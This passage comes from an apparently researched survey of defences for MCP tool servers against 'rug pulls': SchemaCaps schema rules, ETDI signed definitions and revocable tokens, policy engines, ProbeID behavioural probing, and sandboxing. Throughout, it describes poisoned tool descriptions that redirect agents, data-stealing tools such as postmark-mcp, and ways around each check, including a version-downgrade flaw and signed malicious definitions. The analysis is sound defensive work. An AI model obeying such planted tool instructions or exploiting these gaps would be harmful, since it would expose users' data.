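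Of the 1,197 schema changes, 580 kept every old call valid, and 412 of those widened the schema. Many of the 412 were probably harmless, such as a new option for sorting results. The researchers counted at least 76 that added or widened an argument that affects what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

Ameur and colleagues tried to identify such arguments by name, which would have cut the requests to 413. But this method missed some important ones, including `saveScript`, so the rule treats every argument as potentially important by default.

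They also replayed six real changes, including Desktop Commander's `shell` argument and a `webhookUrl` argument in the Firecrawl server. Their software suspended the tool in all six cases, as ordinary pinning would have done. An earlier version of the rule had let through 27 of 330 widening changes in an artificial benchmark. After two fixes, it let through none of those 330 and none of a second set of 333.

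However, the rule has a serious gap because the host keeps the approval without asking the user when only a tool's description changes, and a changed description is the original form of the rug pull. Under the SchemaCaps rule, the host would have accepted the poisoned description of `list_dir` in Rashidi's test. It would also miss an instruction hidden in the description of an existing argument, because that text does not affect which values the schema accepts. Ameur and colleagues exclude attacks through descriptions from the scope of their method.

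The gap also accounts for much of the rule's advantage over full pinning. The rule avoids 1,359 of the 2,004 requests, and about 800 of the avoided requests are for changes to descriptions or titles alone. A host that used the rule for schemas but also asked about every changed description would make at least 1,450 requests.

Freezing could handle these changes with fewer interruptions. If only the description has changed, the old schema still works with the server, so the model can keep using the approved description until someone reviews the new one.

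## ETDI's signed definitions and what they leave unchecked

Definition pinning lets a host tell that a tool's definition has changed, but not who changed it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed as an extension to MCP, adds a digital signature that lets the host check who made the change. Pinning also misses changes in what a tool does, and ETDI aims to catch some of these.

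### What the provider signs

A tool's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The provider signs each definition with the private key. A client with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key issued the definition and that nobody has altered it since.

ETDI extends the tool definition in the current Model Context Protocol specification with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, which the user sees when approving the tool. The signature also covers these additions. Any change to the tool's functions, description, schema or permissions requires a new version and a new signature.

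The client also has to know whose key it is using. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping trusted keys with the host, keeping them in a registry or relying on a certificate system like the one used for secure websites, but don't choose among them. A user learns little at first from an unknown developer's valid signature, though it can later show that an update came from the same developer.

### How the client checks a definition

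Bhatt and colleagues set out the check in pseudocode. The client first verifies the signature and rejects the tool if that fails. It then looks up the version the user last approved, which leads to one of five outcomes:

| Definition received, with a valid signature | Client's response | Is it stored as approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool not seen before | Asks the user | If the user agrees |
| Same version, same content | Does not ask | Yes, as before |
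| Same version, different content | Logs tampering and asks the user | If the user agrees |
| Newer version | Asks the user | If the user agrees |
| Older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to policy | Yes, without asking |

An attacker who breaks into a provider's server but doesn't have the private key cannot get a new description past the signature check. This is an advantage over definition pinning, which would detect the change but leave the decision to a user who might approve it without reading it. The advantage disappears if the provider keeps the private key on the same server.

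The listing mishandles older versions, the case in the last row. For these it contains only a log message and a comment that policy should decide whether to allow, warn or block, so the code as written goes on to its final step and stores the older definition as the approved one.

An outsider could use this to bring back an old signed definition with a known weakness. A dishonest provider could write a new, poisoned definition, label it version 0.9 and sign it. The client would accept it without asking the user, because this branch never compares the content with anything the user has approved. The listing is a simplified sketch, and the flaw is easy to fix. The client should ask the user about any definition whose hash they have not approved, whatever its version number.

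### Tokens that an identity provider can revoke

A second form of ETDI uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting one service limited access to another. The tool's provider registers with an identity provider, a service such as Auth0 or Okta that verifies accounts. The identity provider issues a signed token that lists the tool, its version and its scopes, which are permissions such as reading a calendar. The client accepts tokens only from identity providers it trusts, and asks the user to approve the tool again if the version or scopes differ from those the user approved.

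The identity provider can also revoke a token, which disables the tool in every client that checks for revocation. Neither pinning nor a plain signature offers this. If `postmark-mcp` had used ETDI, hosts could have refused to call it once someone reported it to the identity provider, which could have helped users who still had it installed after its developer deleted it from npm.

Revocation only helps after someone has discovered the attack. ETDI also depends on how carefully the identity provider checks who registers, since an attacker can open an account too.

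### Policies and call chains

Bhatt and colleagues add an optional policy engine, a program that decides whether each call may go ahead. Before a call, the host or server sends the engine the tool's identity, the requested action, the file or other resource involved, and context such as the user and the time. The engine then applies written rules, one of which might let a tool read files in a project folder but not elsewhere.

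In a shadowing attack like Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, such a rule could block a message to an unknown number if the host passed the recipient to the engine. The user would not have to notice the number in a confirmation prompt.

Another component tracks which tools have called which others during a session. It can forbid calls between particular pairs of tools, limit the length of a chain of calls, or stop a tool with few permissions from using a more powerful one. This would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the malicious tool did not call any other tools.

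### A prototype without an evaluation

Bhatt and colleagues link to a prototype and argue that the design is secure, but they report no measurements. They did not run attacks against the prototype, time the checks or study how users respond to the prompts, although they name delay and re-approval among the challenges.

The prototype is a modified version of MCP's Python SDK. Its package page, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, describes ETDI as opt-in and compatible with ordinary servers and clients. The sample client accepts tools that don't use ETDI, but the strictest of the three security levels rejects unverified tools. Compatibility makes adoption easier, but an attacker has little reason to sign a tool if the client accepts unsigned ones.

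MCP has not adopted ETDI. The specification has no field for a tool's version, signature or required permissions. In late November 2026, the MCP index of accepted and final proposals contained nothing on signed definitions. The closest proposal is Attested Tool-Server Admission, which the MCP security group's June 2026 agenda listed as a draft.

No major host appears to have adopted ETDI either. An ETDI client would ask the user to approve a tool again after its schema changed, but none of the six products whose behaviour Ameur and colleagues could determine did so. ETDI has had more influence on research. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, cites it as an example of a defence based on cryptographic provenance.

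*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a later proposal, combines signed definitions with pinning and also signs individual messages. Its August 2026 revision is still an internet draft, which is a working document and not a standard.

### When the provider is dishonest

A signature identifies who issued a definition, but a malicious provider has a valid key of its own. Sharif acknowledges that such a provider "can sign their own poisoned tool definitions with a valid signature".

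The operator of Deadbugz, for example, controlled both the harmless and the malicious definitions and could have signed both. If both had the same version number, an ETDI client would find that the content no longer matched the stored hash and would ask the user to approve the definition again. A higher version number would also trigger a prompt. Either way, the protection comes from re-approval, as with definition pinning, and it fails if the user agrees without reading.

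Like definition pinning, ETDI's signatures would also have missed the changes to Deadbugz's prompt templates.

Signatures are most useful against impostors and intruders. If the client already has a company's real key, signatures could expose a copy of "SecureDocs Scanner" that falsely names that company as its provider. They offer much less protection against a developer who publishes a useful tool under their own name and later turns it against its users.

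### Behaviour that changes behind the definition

In Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull, the "Daily Wallpaper" tool starts searching the user's Documents folder and uploading financial files, but its definition and version number stay the same. This change is hard for ETDI to detect because the signature remains valid and the hash still matches. Three other parts of the design might catch it.

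A tool's definition can include a hash of its API contract, which is a document, such as an OpenAPI specification, that describes which requests a service accepts and what it returns. With the hash included, any change to the contract also changes the definition, and the client asks for approval again. For instance, this would reveal that a wallpaper service had started to accept a new argument.

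But the new code in "Daily Wallpaper" copies files in the background while the tool accepts the same request, changes the wallpaper and returns the same result, so the contract can stay the same. A provider who did change the contract could leave the old hash in the definition, and the client would notice only if it fetched the contract and computed the hash itself. Even that check would cover only the provider's description of the code.

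Scopes could stop the theft if the documents were in an online storage service that checked the tool's token, because the service would refuse the request when the token lacked permission to read documents. But a program on the user's own machine can open a local file without showing a token, and "Daily Wallpaper" already has the internet permission it needs to upload the file.

*Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, the project's design document, describes a case in which a tool's behaviour changes but its token does not. In the diagram for this case, the client has the identity provider check the token "against actual behavior", and the identity provider detects a violation. According to the text, this works only if the client or identity provider can compare the operation with the token's scopes. The document doesn't explain how either would find out that a tool had opened a local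 file.

The policy engine would also miss the search. The host checks with the engine whether "Daily Wallpaper" may change the wallpaper, and the engine allows it. The search then happens inside the tool, after that check. The engine could catch it only if the server submitted every file access for approval, which a malicious server would not do. Bhatt and colleagues recognise this problem and call for certified or audited components that guarantee these checks.

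The same reasoning applies to `postmark-mcp`, whose interface also did not change. ETDI addresses the narrow kind of rug pull much better than the broad kind, even though the ETDI paper defines "rug pull" broadly.

### ProbeID: testing what a tool returns

Another approach is to test the tool itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, argue that a definition fixed at approval cannot reveal a later change in behaviour, and they cite ETDI among the defences with this limit. Their system works as follows:

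1. When an administrator admits a tool, the software uses its input schema to generate up to 512 test inputs, called probes, including extreme values and different combinations of optional arguments.
2. It records the tool's answers, leaving out details that normally vary, such as timestamps.
3. Before the agent uses the tool later, the software sends it some or all of the same probes.
4. It scores the difference between each new answer and the recorded one from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.
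5. If the average is too high, it refuses the tool.

Choosing the probes secretly makes it harder for an attacker to prepare the right answers. If a changed tool still gives the original answer for a fraction ρ of inputs, the software's m random probes will all miss the change with probability ρ^m. For example, 32 probes would miss a change affecting 5% of inputs about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

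Some tools' answers vary even when nobody has changed the tools, so ProbeID tolerates small differences. In one test with the full set of probes, changes that affected one input in 20 went undetected on 14 of 22 local tools. Chen and colleagues devised a sharper threshold that caught more changes, but only after seeing these results.

They also tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks that used four servers. In the simulated rug pull, altered tools returned wrong answers. The researchers repeated each call on the original tool to find out which answers had changed:

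| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected by wrong answers | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls with wrong answers | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | – | 102 |

ProbeID refused none of the unaltered tools. The benchmark's own task-success score was perfect with and without the attack, so anyone relying on it would have missed the wrong answers.

All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One worked on data that the agent had created earlier in the task but the probes never had. The other's schema allowed only seven distinct probes, none of which triggered the change. More probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool.

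This is a small experiment, and the researchers built the altered tools themselves. It shows that behavioural checks can catch changes that pinning and signatures cannot, but more than half the tasks were still affected.

#### Changes under a fixed version

Chen and colleagues also repeated their probes on 59 tools from 16 published servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. They kept the servers at fixed versions, but seven tools changed their answers by more than their usual variation:

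- Three weather tools returned updated content.
- A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted until its answers bore no resemblance to the originals.
- Three tools began returning error messages in a different form after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because a software library they depended on had changed.

None of this is evidence of malice, but it does show that version pinning doesn't keep a tool's behaviour constant, even for a package on the user's own machine. About one tool in eight changed within three months, probably for innocent reasons. With ProbeID, someone would have to investigate each change and record new reference answers, and they could become as careless about this as users do about repeated approval requests.

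#### Theft that leaves the answers unchanged

ProbeID checks only what a tool returns. Chen and colleagues state that a tool can steal data and still pass if its answers stay the same. "Daily Wallpaper" and `postmark-mcp` fit this description, so ProbeID would miss the two clearest examples of the broad kind of rug pull.

An email tool is also hard to probe, because each probe might send a message. Chen and colleagues say that probes must make only read-only calls or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no harm. A full check can take minutes on a slow remote tool. If a tool is already malicious when the administrator admits it, ProbeID records its malicious behaviour as correct.

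### Limiting what a tool can reach

If a changed tool cannot reach anything valuable, nobody has to detect the change. If "Daily Wallpaper" ran in a sandbox that let it open only its own folder and connect only to its image source, the new code could not read financial documents or send data to any other server. The operating system would enforce these limits regardless of what the provider had signed.

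Bhatt and colleagues compare ETDI to the permission systems of Android and iOS. A phone's operating system, though, can block an app from using something the user has not allowed. ETDI has the provider declare permissions but leaves open how a host would enforce them against a local program. Signed permissions would work well with a sandbox. The host could build the sandbox from the signed list, and the provider would have to publish a new definition to request more access.

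ETDI requires declared permissions, but it signs a tool's definition and not its code. Microsoft's plans for its Windows registry of MCP servers include both signed code and declared privileges, according to Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable*. Stanley also notes that MCP servers often run with all of the user's privileges, and that the official guidance recommends sandboxing and giving each server only the access it needs.

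A gateway between the agent and the server can limit the tool calls themselves. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that intercepts each call, blocks a call if a check hits an error, and records every decision. An unknown agent has no access to tools until someone grants it. Like ETDI's policy engine, such a gateway can stop a suspicious call to a trusted tool, but it cannot monitor what the server does after accepting a call.

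Limits are much less effective when a tool misuses access it needs. `postmark-mcp` had to read emails and send them through Postmark, and the theft used the same route. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let the blind copies through. Stopping them would have required a check on outgoing mail's recipients that the server didn't control. A tool like Desktop Commander, which exists to run commands on the user's computer, is hard to confine without making it useless.

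The user can limit what a remote server receives, but cannot put the provider's machine in a sandbox. A token that lets the server read one calendar is safer than one that gives access to the whole account. The host can also keep credentials and unrelated files away from the model, so that an attacker using a poisoned description has less to steal. Once the server has legitimately received data, the host cannot control what the server's operator does with it.
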